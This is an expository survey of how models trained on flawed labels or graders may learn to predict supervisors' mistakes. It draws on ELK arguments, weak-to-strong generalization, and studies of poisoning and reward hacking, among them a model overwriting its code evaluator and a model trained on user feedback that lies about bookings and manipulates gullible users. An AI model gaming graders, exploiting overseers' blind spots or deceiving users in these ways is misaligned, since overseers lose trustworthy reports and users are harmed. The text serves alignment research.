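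Whether this happens depends on the training questions. If they are easy to reason about in human terms, the labeller model has little work to repeat. If they are too hard, for example because the answer is in an encrypted message, both models fail and neither gains an advantage. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the others, since a well-chosen dataset might contain enough questions between these extremes.

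An intermediate form of the labeller model reasons as well as it can using human concepts. Christiano and colleagues arrive at it by imagining a person who operates the vault and tries to fool an observer. Suppose there are a hundred flaws in the camera's software that people could think of. The operator exploits flaw number 9, and the observer checks for three others and finds nothing wrong. If the operator provides the label, a model that imitates the observer gets it wrong. The intended model gets it right, but so does a labeller model that checks for all hundred flaws. This labeller model fails only when the trick depends on something people don't know, such as an undiscovered fact about transistors, and no person can label those cases correctly.

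This more capable labeller model has no advantage over the intended model on many ordinary mistakes. When a hurried labeller misses a half-hidden chair, a model that reasons carefully in human concepts finds the chair and answers "five", like the intended model. To predict the labeller's answer, "four", it would have to reproduce the labeller's haste as well as their concepts. Mistakes caused by haste therefore push a network to imitate the labeller's limited reasoning. Mistakes caused by missing knowledge favour both forms of the labeller model over the intended one.

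The order in which the system computes its predictions might also distinguish the models. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears an hour later. The system can detect the theft as soon as it has predicted the robber's actions, but it has to predict another hour of events before it can predict what a person will conclude from the video. A penalty on using results that are computed late would then favour the intended model.

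Christiano and colleagues respond with an example of a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if no one can ever find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A model can therefore determine what the labeller will believe before it can determine the truth. If such shortcuts ever save time in training, a model can learn to stop computing as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

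People could also compare answers across many situations and penalise a model whose answers are inconsistent. Keeping its answers consistent might take the labeller model more computation than reporting the truth would. But the extra computation may be small compared with what translation requires. If the system's net is a trillion times the size of the person's, the labeller model could use a net only twice the size of the person's to detect where people's expectations are wrong, and adjust its answers accordingly. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from watertight, and think some consistency check may still give the intended model a large advantage.

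### A cost on every answer

These penalties are proposals. Ordinary training does not penalize a network for computation time, and a network of fixed size performs roughly the same number of operations for each word whatever it is computing. However, any part of the network that predicts the labeller is unavailable for other work.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar disadvantage in his 2023 report on scheming, in which a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer has to work out how good behaviour serves its plan, while a model that simply wants to do the task can skip that step. Carlsmith gives this as one reason to worry less about scheming, since the extra reasoning might harm a schemer's performance in training. A model that predicts its labeller needs no such plan, but it also takes an extra step if it first works out the truth and then how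 the labeller would judge it.

The computation needed to predict the labeller recurs with every example, while the description is counted only once. If predicting the labeller raises the loss by an average of c bits per example, the net saving is only s − c bits per example. When c is larger than s, the labeller model's disadvantage grows with more data, and it never breaks even.

A labeller model that perfectly predicts the mistakes on hard questions saves 0.036 bits per example. If running it carries a penalty c of 0.01 bits per example, an invented figure, a 9,000-bit labeller model breaks even after about 345,000 examples instead of 249,000. A labeller model that predicts only half the mistakes saves 0.0135 bits per example, and the same c raises its break-even point from 669,000 examples to about 2.6 million. With a slightly higher c, it would never break even. When mistakes are rare,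 a small computation penalty on each example therefore matters much more than a description length of thousands of bits.

A larger network can lower c because it is likely to have more spare capacity, so predicting the labeller displaces less. A network can also lower c by confining the extra work to the questions that need it. If it could model the labeller only on the hard 5% of questions, without adding to c on the rest, c would fall from 0.01 to 0.0005.

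### Reasoning in writing

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can handle an easy question in a line and spend several paragraphs on a hard one. Each written word gives the network another pass through its layers, and the text stores intermediate results. A model can then reason about its labeller at length even if it can't do so in a single pass.

The auditing study contains direct evidence that writing helps. Marks and colleagues report that a hidden scratchpad, where the model could plan, improved its ability to recall the errors and apply them. To produce the example answers, they gave the scratchpad to the model that had read the documents and told it to maximise its reward. In one case, the model wrote in the scratchpad that it should use the style of variable name that reward models prefer, then wrote the code that way.

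They then deleted the scratchpads and the instructions and trained the model on the remaining questions and answers. Afterwards it exploited the held-out errors on 34% of suitable occasions without writing a plan. Written reasoning had made the behaviour easier to produce, and training then taught the network to do it directly. A model of the labeller could come to take little compute to run in the same way, if people train a network on answers that an earlier version reached by reasoning at length about the labeller.

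This experiment shows what a model can do when told to maximise reward. It does not show that a few wrong labels would lead a model to reason this way unprompted, and the model tested was not one of the newer systems that learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning. For those systems, a model of the labeller may also be short to describe, since "what would the grader accept?" is a short sentence and training can reinforce it after a single useful occurrence. But training reinforces it only if it changes the result. On the 99% of questions where the labeller is right, a model that includes this step reaches the same answer as one that does not, and writes more text to do so.

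Writing out the reasoning also changes what the labeller model has to do. Faced with the hidden chair, a model might write that a leg is visible behind the sofa, that there are therefore five chairs, and that someone counting quickly would say four. It has then written the right answer before it starts to predict the labeller's. Both models have done the translation into human terms that Christiano feared would be so demanding, and the labeller model needs the additional step of prediction. If training also favours shorter reasoning, that step is worth its length only if it improves the model's answers enough on the examples the labeller got wrong. A model that imitates a hasty count avoids the extra step because it never writes down the fifth chair.

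## What strong models do with a weak supervisor's mistakes

Researchers can measure how often a network copies its labeller's mistakes if they know which labels are wrong. They can, for example, have a weaker model label questions whose answers they already know. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model in place of a human supervisor to study what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves.

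### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and called it the supervisor. The supervisor labelled fresh examples, and they fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best it could do. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

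(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that reproduces its supervisor's answers exactly also scores 60%, so it recovers none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The three types of task were 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers per question; chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move; and pairs of chatbot replies, where it had to pick the one a person had preferred.

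| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the student is only a little stronger | Falls |
| Preferred replies | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

Students almost always did better than the supervisors they were trained to match, so they were not simply learning to predict their labeller. But most fell well short of their ceiling.

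These supervisors were wrong far more than 1% of the time. Burns and colleagues mention weak labels with accuracies from 60% to around 80%. The break-even formula gives a saving of 0.72 bits per example for a student that perfectly predicts a supervisor with a 20% mistake rate, about nine times the saving at 1%. Over 13,000 labels, the student would save 9,400 bits, enough to offset the complexity of a 9,000-bit model of the labeller, compared with only 1,050 bits at a 1% mistake rate. A student that resists this much pressure should more easily resist the pressure from a 1% mistake rate, provided that the mistakes are equally hard to predict.

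The form of the labels weakens the comparison a little. For the language questions and the chatbot replies, the supervisor gave probabilities, while human labels usually give only an answer. If a student is 99% confident in the right answer, a label that puts 0.6 on the wrong one pushes the student by only 0.59, compared with 0.99 for a label that puts 1 on it. Burns and colleagues found that the supervisors' confidence was usually well calibrated, so the supervisors probably made many of their mistakes with low confidence.

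### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly. Christiano reached the same conclusion about human labellers. Burns and colleagues trained their students on limited data, with two passes over the language questions, five over the chess puzzles and one over the chatbot replies.

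On the chatbot replies, students much stronger than their supervisor often grew more accurate at first, but their accuracy started to fall well before the end of the single pass through the data. They had not yet seen any example twice, so memorised labels cannot explain the fall. They were learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new examples. When the student was only slightly stronger than the supervisor, accuracy usually kept rising. Such a student would get many of the same questions wrong anyway, so copying the supervisor's mistakes lowers its accuracy less.

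To measure how much this hurt performance, Burns and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the true labels was highest, which is impossible in practice without those labels. Stopping there raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot replies and 15 on the language questions. Stopping based on the supervisor's held-out labels gave only a third of that improvement on the language questions, as expected when those labels contain the same kinds of mistake.

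In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) calculate exactly how the number of labels affects a student in a simple case. The teacher and the student are both linear models with p coefficients, and the student trains until it fits the teacher's labels perfectly. Once it has trained on p independent examples, the only coefficients that fit them all are the teacher's, errors included. With fewer examples, many settings fit, and training picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which leaves out part of what the teacher learned. The student does better than the teacher if the missing part contains more noise than signal, which happens when the number of labels lies in a certain range. Below that range the student misses too much of the signal, and above it the student inherits the noise.

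More labels are not always harmful. In a second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the teacher. When the number of features limited the student more than the number of labels did, extra labels only made its estimates more precise, because the limit on features had already determined how much of the teacher's error could reach the student.

In a large study of language models trained on the outputs of other models, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that beyond a certain number of teacher-labelled examples, the student's advantage over its teacher shrank towards zero, even when the student was much more capable. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar effect from longer training in small networks of the type used for images: with plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but further training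 could then make it worse. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in a regression setting, training on biased weak labels does not converge on the right function as the data grows.

All of this agrees with the fourth step of Christiano's argument, that the advantage of predicting mistakes grows with the amount of data. But the evidence comes from supervisors that made mistakes constantly, and with a mistake rate of 1%, accuracy could start to fall far later.

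### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured copying by how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80. At least ten of those agreements must be on wrong answers, so the student has reproduced at least a third of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. On all three types of task, students trained in the plain way often had an agreement rate noticeably higher than their supervisor's accuracy.

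But the larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less than the smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because a larger network has more capacity to fit the labels. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data. In terms of complexity, a model of the supervisor may take so many bits that the available training does not push the student to learn it, even with a 20% mistake rate.

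The result goes against the expectation that a larger network can model its labeller more easily and predicts more of the labeller's mistakes. Accidental agreement may explain part of it. On a question with two possible answers, a student that gets the question wrong automatically agrees with a supervisor that also got it wrong. A small student may do so because it cannot answer the question, without having learned anything about the supervisor. A larger student can answer more of these questions, so it agrees with fewer mistakes even if its tendency to copy is the same. In chess there are many possible wrong moves, so accidental agreement is less likely, but agreement with the supervisor still fell as students got larger. The larger chess students nevertheless recovered less of the gap, which is possible because a student can disagree with its supervisor and still be wrong.

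A student model that copies its supervisor's mistakes can still contain the right answers. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations without changing the network. Probes trained on correct labels reached an average accuracy of 72% on the original large models and 78% on the same models after fine-tuning on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on faulty labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the network, even though the network's own answers repeated some of the faults. A model that detects the fifth chair but answers "four" would show the same mismatch between its activations and its answers.

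Burns and colleagues also reduced copying by changing the loss. They replaced the weak label with a mixture of that label and the student's current answer, rounded to a definite yes or no. For the largest students, the student's answer eventually made up three quarters of the mixture. If a label is certain but wrong and the student currently favours the right answer, the mixture gives the right answer a probability of 0.75, so training no longer pushes the student to switch to the wrong one. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, whose answers are less reliable, it worked slightly worse than plain training.

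### When the supervisor is easy to predict

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues controlled how easily the student could predict the supervisor's mistakes. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features that a medium-sized model computes for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of these features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. After training on 13,000 labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

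Next they replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels and flipped some at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student became far more accurate than its labels. The only difference was that the student could not predict the random mistakes.

The third version combined the two. Burns and colleagues took labels from a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some of them at random. The student removed the random errors but kept the predictable ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the 300-feature supervisor had been before the flips.

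They also went back to full language models and labelled each set of questions in several ways, all with the same mistake rate. In one version, the longest questions had the wrong labels. "Reverse the answer if the question is long" is a very short error rule, and students learned these mistakes much faster than those of a real weak model. When labels were flipped at random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Students of real weak models fell in between, improving for a while before they began to copy the mistakes.

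In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question stating which answer the supervisor thought was correct, so the student could predict the supervisor's label by reading one word. The table collects the results.

| Source of the wrong labels | What the student needs to predict them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with fewer of the same features | Ignore the extra features | Little improvement on the supervisor |
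| Random flips | Impossible | Much more accurate than the labels |
| 300-feature classifier plus random flips | Possible only for the classifier's mistakes | About as accurate as the classifier without flips |
| Longest questions reversed | A short rule about length | Copies the mistakes early in training |
| Weak model, with its opinion in the question | Read the opinion | Recovers 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the opinion |

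In the last case, even the altered loss recovered only about 5% of the gap, compared with about 80% without the added sentence. The students' resistance to the supervisor's mistakes almost disappears when modelling the supervisor adds almost no complexity, so that resistance seems to have depended on the supervisor being hard to predict.

Burns and colleagues ran the test with the added sentence because their students found the supervisor hard to imitate, which may be a major difference from human supervision. The students had not been pretrained to imitate small language models, and had little reason to learn what such a model gets wrong. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, particularly if they learn from human writing as current models do. The trend towards less copying in larger students could then reverse. In the auditing experiment by Marks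 and colleagues, a model that had read about its judge's errors exploited some that training had never rewarded, although its training examples contained far more errors than ordinary labels do. Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct check, in which third-grade children would supervise the strongest available models.

They also worried that the pretraining text may have contained many of the answers, in which case weak labels only had to bring them out. To test this, they used image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, was right on 56.6% of images. Its two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, closing 58% and 42% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and what each student achieved with correct labels. So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. But these image models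 were not trained on text about people either, so they are a poor test of whether a network will use a model of its labeller.

### Mistakes that cost other answers

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student must correct its teacher's mistakes because it cannot fit them without getting other answers wrong.

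Their example is a crude teacher for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly. A second student uses a representation that places texts with similar meanings close together. The teacher wrongly labels a review negative because it says "the villain is horrible, in the best way", but correctly labels other reviews that express the same enthusiasm in different words. If the second student treats all these reviews alike, it cannot copy the mistake without also labelling the others negative.

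The theory expresses this with a number c, called the expansion, which measures how closely the correctly labelled examples of a class surround the wrongly labelled ones. Two texts are neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. Suppose the student always gives neighbours the same answer, and the teacher is wrong on a fraction a of the class. Under some further conditions, the bound is

student's true error ≤ student's disagreement with the teacher + a × (1 − 1.5c).

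A perfect copy of the teacher would have no disagreement with it and a true error of a. The inequality would then require a to be smaller than itself for any c above zero, so a student of this type cannot copy its teacher exactly.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Among negative reviews with a label, the teacher was wrong on 11%, the estimated expansion was 0.85, and the student was wrong on at most 4% across five training runs. Among positive reviews, the teacher was wrong on 33%, the expansion was 0.50, and the student was wrong on up to 35%. The student corrected the teacher where mistakes were fewer and more closely surrounded by correct labels.

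This seems encouraging for a mistake rate of 1%, because there are 99 correct labels for each wrong one. But the correct labels help only if they are on examples similar to the mislabelled ones. If a labeller always overlooks half-hidden chairs, most of the examples similar to a mislabelled one are mislabelled too.

The theory of Lang and colleagues rules out copying an isolated mistake, whereas a complexity penalty only discourages it. Suppose a network gives the same answer to ten similar questions, one of which has a wrong label. Changing the shared answer to match that label would gain one agreement and lose nine. To copy the mistake and keep the other nine agreements, the network has to represent whatever sets that question apart, and the extra bits this takes are the complexity added by an error rule. A small network may lack the capacity for this, but a large one, or one that already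 represents what people tend to overlook, may be able to separate the question with few extra bits.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the overall size of an error may then matter very little. They study students that learn linearly, for instance by fitting a linear classifier to fixed features, and measure error by its square. The supervisor's error splits into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they cannot. In the simplest case,

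student's error = error it would make with perfect labels + expressible part of the supervisor's error.

The student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can express and none of the error that it cannot. Li and Cai give an example of two situations in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A supervisor with small errors that the student can express can be worse for the student than one with large errors that it cannot express.

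The student learns any error its features can express, however small. If 1% of labels are wrong in a way that the features capture, the student reproduces those errors, and the other 99% of labels don't correct them. However, this calculation assumes unlimited data and, in the simplest case, no preference for simpler solutions among those the features allow. Under these conditions, the break-even argument also predicts that the student will learn any predictable mistake.

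### Supervisors with similar blind spots

A student learns nothing new from a wrong label if it would have made the same mistake as its supervisor, just as a missed chair doesn't separate the two models when the network has also missed it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such shared mistakes matter. The study used 12 pairs of openly available language models, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study. For each pair, it measured how much more the two models' answers agreed than their accuracies alone would produce.

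Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between the two models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for those differences, the correlation was −0.35. They point out that neither correlation proves that similarity is the cause.

On average, the supervisors were right on 79% of questions and wrong on about 21%. The students started at 75%, reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels, and could have reached 86% with correct labels. They closed a little under half of the gap between the supervisors' accuracy and what they could have reached with correct labels, close to what Burns and colleagues found with much larger models.

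Goel and colleagues also looked at the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student's model got right when trained on correct labels. These questions can distinguish the intended model from a copy of the supervisor. Students trained with the loss that Burns and colleagues had altered to discourage copying gave the right answer on 72% of them and the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28%.

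The students also learned from their supervisors' strengths. On questions where the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, the students were right 42% of the time. A method that made students ignore their supervisors would lose this benefit.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also mention an earlier study in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. If language models come to share people's blind spots, the intended model will make some of the same mistakes as the labeller model, so fewer human mistakes will distinguish the two. But a model that has learned to reason as people do may also predict the remaining mistakes more easily.

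More recent work on language models confirms that wrong labels cause harm. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) finds that strong models in three model families overfit to their supervisors' wrong answers on mathematics questions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) improves results by using the strong model's own answers on questions it can probably answer, since some of the weak labels do more harm than good. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that models trained only on weak labels that another network predicts to be right do almost as well as models trained on correct labels. These studies are about a weak supervisor's mistakes, so they don't show what a strong model does with the rarer mistakes of a careful person.

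### What scale does to rare signals

A careful person's mistakes are rarer than a weak model's, so it also matters how scale affects the learning of rare patterns. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that networks learn in separate units, or quanta, each of which lowers the loss on only some of the data. Networks learn the most frequently useful units first. A larger network has room for more units, so it learns rarer ones too. The average loss can fall smoothly as networks grow even if each unit appears suddenly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data consisting of many small puzzles, some much more common than others.

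In this model, a rule for one kind of labelling mistake would be a unit far down the list. A small network would never learn it, because more useful units would take up all its capacity. A larger network would eventually learn it, however small the fraction of the data it applies to. The model also assumes that a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a unit, so a bigger dataset with the same mistake rate lets it learn rarer units.

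The break-even calculation follows a similar pattern. In the example with 200 kinds of mistake, only the most common kind justifies the added complexity of its own rule when there are 100,000 questions. With a million questions, 19 kinds do, and together they make up about 60% of the mistakes.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) provides experimental evidence that the number of corrupted documents in a language model's training data can matter more than their fraction. The number needed to implant an unwanted behaviour stayed nearly constant across model sizes, even though the larger models trained on much more ordinary text, which made the corrupted documents a smaller fraction of their data.

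That is close to the break-even table, where the number of mistakes needed changes little as they become rarer. It fits less well with the formula from Wurgaft and colleagues, in which evidence can accumulate more slowly than the data, so rarer mistakes have to be more numerous. It also contrasts with the finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. The results may differ because an implanted behaviour can be very simple, which makes it easier to learn than a weak model's complicated errors.

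Souly and colleagues built their documents so that each one trained the model to give the same response to the same cue. The cue hardly ever occurred in ordinary text, so almost nothing there counteracted this training. Few labellers are that consistent. Someone who leaves out a half-hidden chair in one video may notice it in the next, and the second label then cancels part of what the model learned from the first. The behaviour implanted by the documents was also a single narrow habit, closer to an error rule than to a model of a labeller.

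## When the model's own behaviour decides how often mistakes occur

When people label the data before training starts, the model can't change how many labels are wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a network that imitates human ratings, or a program that runs tests. If the grader rewards a wrong answer, the model produces more answers like it, which gives the grader more chances to repeat the mistake.

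### From one answer in a thousand to nearly all of them

Suppose the labeller grades answers to the hard questions in the invented dataset instead of writing them. It is wrong about one hard question in five, so an honest, correct answer earns the reward 80% of the time. It also trusts any official-looking document, so a wrong answer that cites a fake document always earns the reward. At first, 0.1% of the model's answers are of this kind, and the rest are honest and correct.

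After each round, the engineers keep only the rewarded answers and train the model to reproduce them. The share of each kind of answer then changes according to

new share = old share × (its reward rate / average reward rate).

The ratio of invented-document answers to honest ones grows by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, per round.

| Round | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
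| Share of answers citing an invented document | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 45% | 88% | 99% |

In a fixed dataset, the share would still be 0.1% at the end. Here the average reward rises from 80% to almost 100% while accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 1%, so anyone watching only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

An answer that starts at 0.01% of samples instead of 0.1% reaches half of all samples only about ten rounds later. The difference in reward matters much more. If honest answers earned the reward 99% of the time, the invented documents would need nearly 690 rounds to reach half, compared with 31 in the example.

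The same growth appears in recorded training runs, though less regularly. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which language models learned to solve coding problems while a flawed program checked their answers. They looked for the step at which at least half of the answers were reward hacks, which exploit the flaw instead of solving the problem. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. The learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems all affected the timing. Deng and colleagues could train 96.6% longer before hacking took over by choosing a better order and schedule for the same problems.

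They also built a simulator that tracks only how often the model gives correct, hacking and other answers to each problem, and how rewards on one problem affect the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model, then used it to predict the median takeover step for a larger model with an error of 11.3%. The feedback between answers and rewards therefore seems regular enough to predict without looking inside the network.

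### Answers that the model never tries

In reinforcement learning, if the model never samples a kind of answer, that answer earns no reward and creates no training pressure, even if the grader would readily have approved it. In supervised learning, by contrast, a wrong label can teach a model an answer it would never have given.

An answer with a share of 0.1% appears in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 samples, but it will still appear many times over a long run. The runs in *SimHack* averaged about 59,000 answers each, so an answer with a probability of one in ten million would have less than a 1% chance of appearing at all in a run of that length. A model will probably sample a near miss like "four chairs" by accident, but an elaborate scheme to deceive the grader is much less likely to appear by chance, unless the model can plan it.

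In *Steering RL Training*, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model discovered within 80 to 100 steps that it could overwrite the function that evaluated its code. By the end of training, it attempted this in nearly all its answers, including those with a correct solution. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, reports that such behaviour was harder to produce than expected. Models from the same family learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers told them to look for hacks. A model therefore won't necessarily find a loophole in the available training time.

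### Why the average error rate is not enough

Recent work on noisy verifiers, programs that sometimes misjudge an answer, gives a simple condition for successful training. *Rate or Fate?* defines

J = share of right answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded.

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training pushes the share of wrong answers towards zero if J is above zero, and increases it until wrong answers dominate if J is below zero. When J is positive, noise mainly slows learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a reason. Many methods subtract the average reward of a group of answers from each reward, which cancels the rate at which the verifier rewards wrong answers and leaves a signal proportional to J. If a verifier misjudges a random 1% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, J is 0.98, so the mistakes weaken the signal by only 2%.

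This result treats all wrong answers alike. In the example, suppose that wrong answers without an invented document earn the reward 5% of the time. While invented documents are rare, J is about 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, which seems safe. But the grader rewards invented documents more often than right answers, so they become more common. Once they make up about 79% of all wrong answers, J reaches zero, even though the grader has not changed.

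Corrections based on average error rates have the same weakness. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a correction that removes the reward's bias on average. With the rates in the example, subtracting 0.05 from every reward and dividing by 0.75 gives right answers an average of 1 and ordinary wrong answers an average of 0. An answer with an invented document gets 1.27, so it still earns the highest reward. The correction works for random mistakes, but predictable ones need a correction specific to the answers that cause them.

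*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore focuses on silent false positives, wrong answers that a verifier accepts without any sign of a problem. The model can exploit them without access to the verifier's code, because being rewarded for sampling one makes it more likely to sample it again.

### How much a rare reward counts

The proportional rule in the example is only one way to turn rewards into training. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.1%. If that answer is the label in supervised learning, training pushes its score up by 1 − 0.001, or 0.999. If the model must sample the answer to earn a reward, the average push is 0.001 × 0.999, about a thousandth as large.

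*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) traces the difference to what each method maximises. Standard reinforcement learning maximises p, the probability of earning the reward on a question. Cross-entropy training maximises log p, whose gradient is the gradient of p divided by p. The paper's method, MaxRL, moves from maximising p towards maximising log p as it samples more answers per question. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, falls between these two objectives when p is small. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, whereas MaxRL divides by the average reward.

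| Method | Weight on the gradient of p | If p is 0.1% | If p is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1 / √(p(1 − p)) | 32 | 2.5 |
| MaxRL, order 16 | (1 − (1 − p)¹⁶) / p | 16 | 1.25 |
| MaxRL, order 128 | (1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸) / p | 120 | 1.25 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 / p | 1,000 | 1.25 |

The order in the table is roughly the number of answers sampled per question. If no answer earns a reward, MaxRL does not update on that question.

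The weight on a rewarded answer depends on how many answers to the same question earn a reward, not on how rare that kind of answer is. In a group of 16 with a single rewarded answer, GRPO gives that answer a weight of 3.9 and MaxRL gives it 15, according to the formula in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026). If 13 of the 16 earn the reward, the weights fall to 0.48 and 0.23. A rewarded answer that invents a document therefore gets little extra weight on questions where honest answers usually succeed. It gets much more on questions the model cannot otherwise answer, where it may be the only rewarded answer in the group. Human graders are also more likely to make mistakes on those questions.

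Tajwar and colleagues tested how much this weighting matters by training an image classifier with a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 for any other. Standard reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training. The rewards in this test were correct, but the formula gives mistaken and correct rewards the same weight, so a method that learns better from rare successes should also learn faster from rare mistakes.

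The training method also affects how much a low starting share delays an exploit. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for honest answers and one for invented documents, and standard reinforcement learning updates both by plain gradient steps. The rarer an answer is, the less each step raises its score, so an answer that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to reach a half share. Under the proportional rule, starting ten times rarer added only ten rounds.

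Many training set-ups include a penalty for straying from the starting model. This is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answer probabilities have moved. For a given question, the best compromise between reward and penalty satisfies

final odds = starting odds × e^(difference in reward / β).

The difference in reward between the two kinds of answer in the example is 0.2. With β at 0.1, answers with invented documents level off at 0.7% of all answers, however long training lasts. With β at 0.01, they make up almost all answers. The two kinds are equally common when β is about 0.029.

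A starting share of 0.1% acts like about 10 bits of extra description length. In the fixed-rate arithmetic, enough data outweighs any such disadvantage. More training doesn't do so here, because the reward and the penalty both apply to the average answer and training longer changes neither. This protection disappears if engineers repeatedly replace the starting model with the latest one. With β at 0.1, the share of invented documents would then settle at 0.7%, 5%, 29% and 75% after successive stages of training.

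### Two gullible users in a hundred

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns when only a small minority of graders are easy to exploit. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations and updated the model, using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

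In the initial tests, all the simulated users were gameable, meaning that a harmful answer could win a good rating from them. The model had safety training and at first behaved acceptably almost all the time. It could discover other behaviour only by random sampling. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging people to take drugs. The feedback could therefore begin even though harmful behaviour was very rare at the start.

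Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users gameable in a setting where people discuss personal problems. The model received notes on each user from earlier conversations, including traits that distinguished gameable users from the rest. It learned to give harmful answers to the gameable users and behaved normally with the others. In one comparison, two users called Mateo send the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The model offers to help the one with "independent" traits explore the causes of his anger, but tells the "gullible" one that his staff and family are at fault and that his wife should be more submissive.

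Gameable users make up 2% of the whole population, but the notes let the model identify a group in which nearly every user would reward the harmful answer. The other 98% discourage harmful answers to themselves but have little effect on how the model treats the gameable users. They do limit the feedback, because the model can raise the rate of mistaken rewards from almost none to only about one conversation in fifty unless it finds a way to exploit other users.

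The study confirms that a few exploitable graders can shape a model's behaviour when it has a clear cue to who they are. It does not show how faint the cue can be when only 2% of users are gameable. Williams and colleagues tested subtler differences between users, and a version where only a user's second message revealed that they were gameable, but in those tests half the users were gameable. The model still learned similar behaviour, with slightly more difficulty in some cases. The users were also simulated, mostly by the same type of model as the one in training, which may make their reactions easier to predict than real people's.

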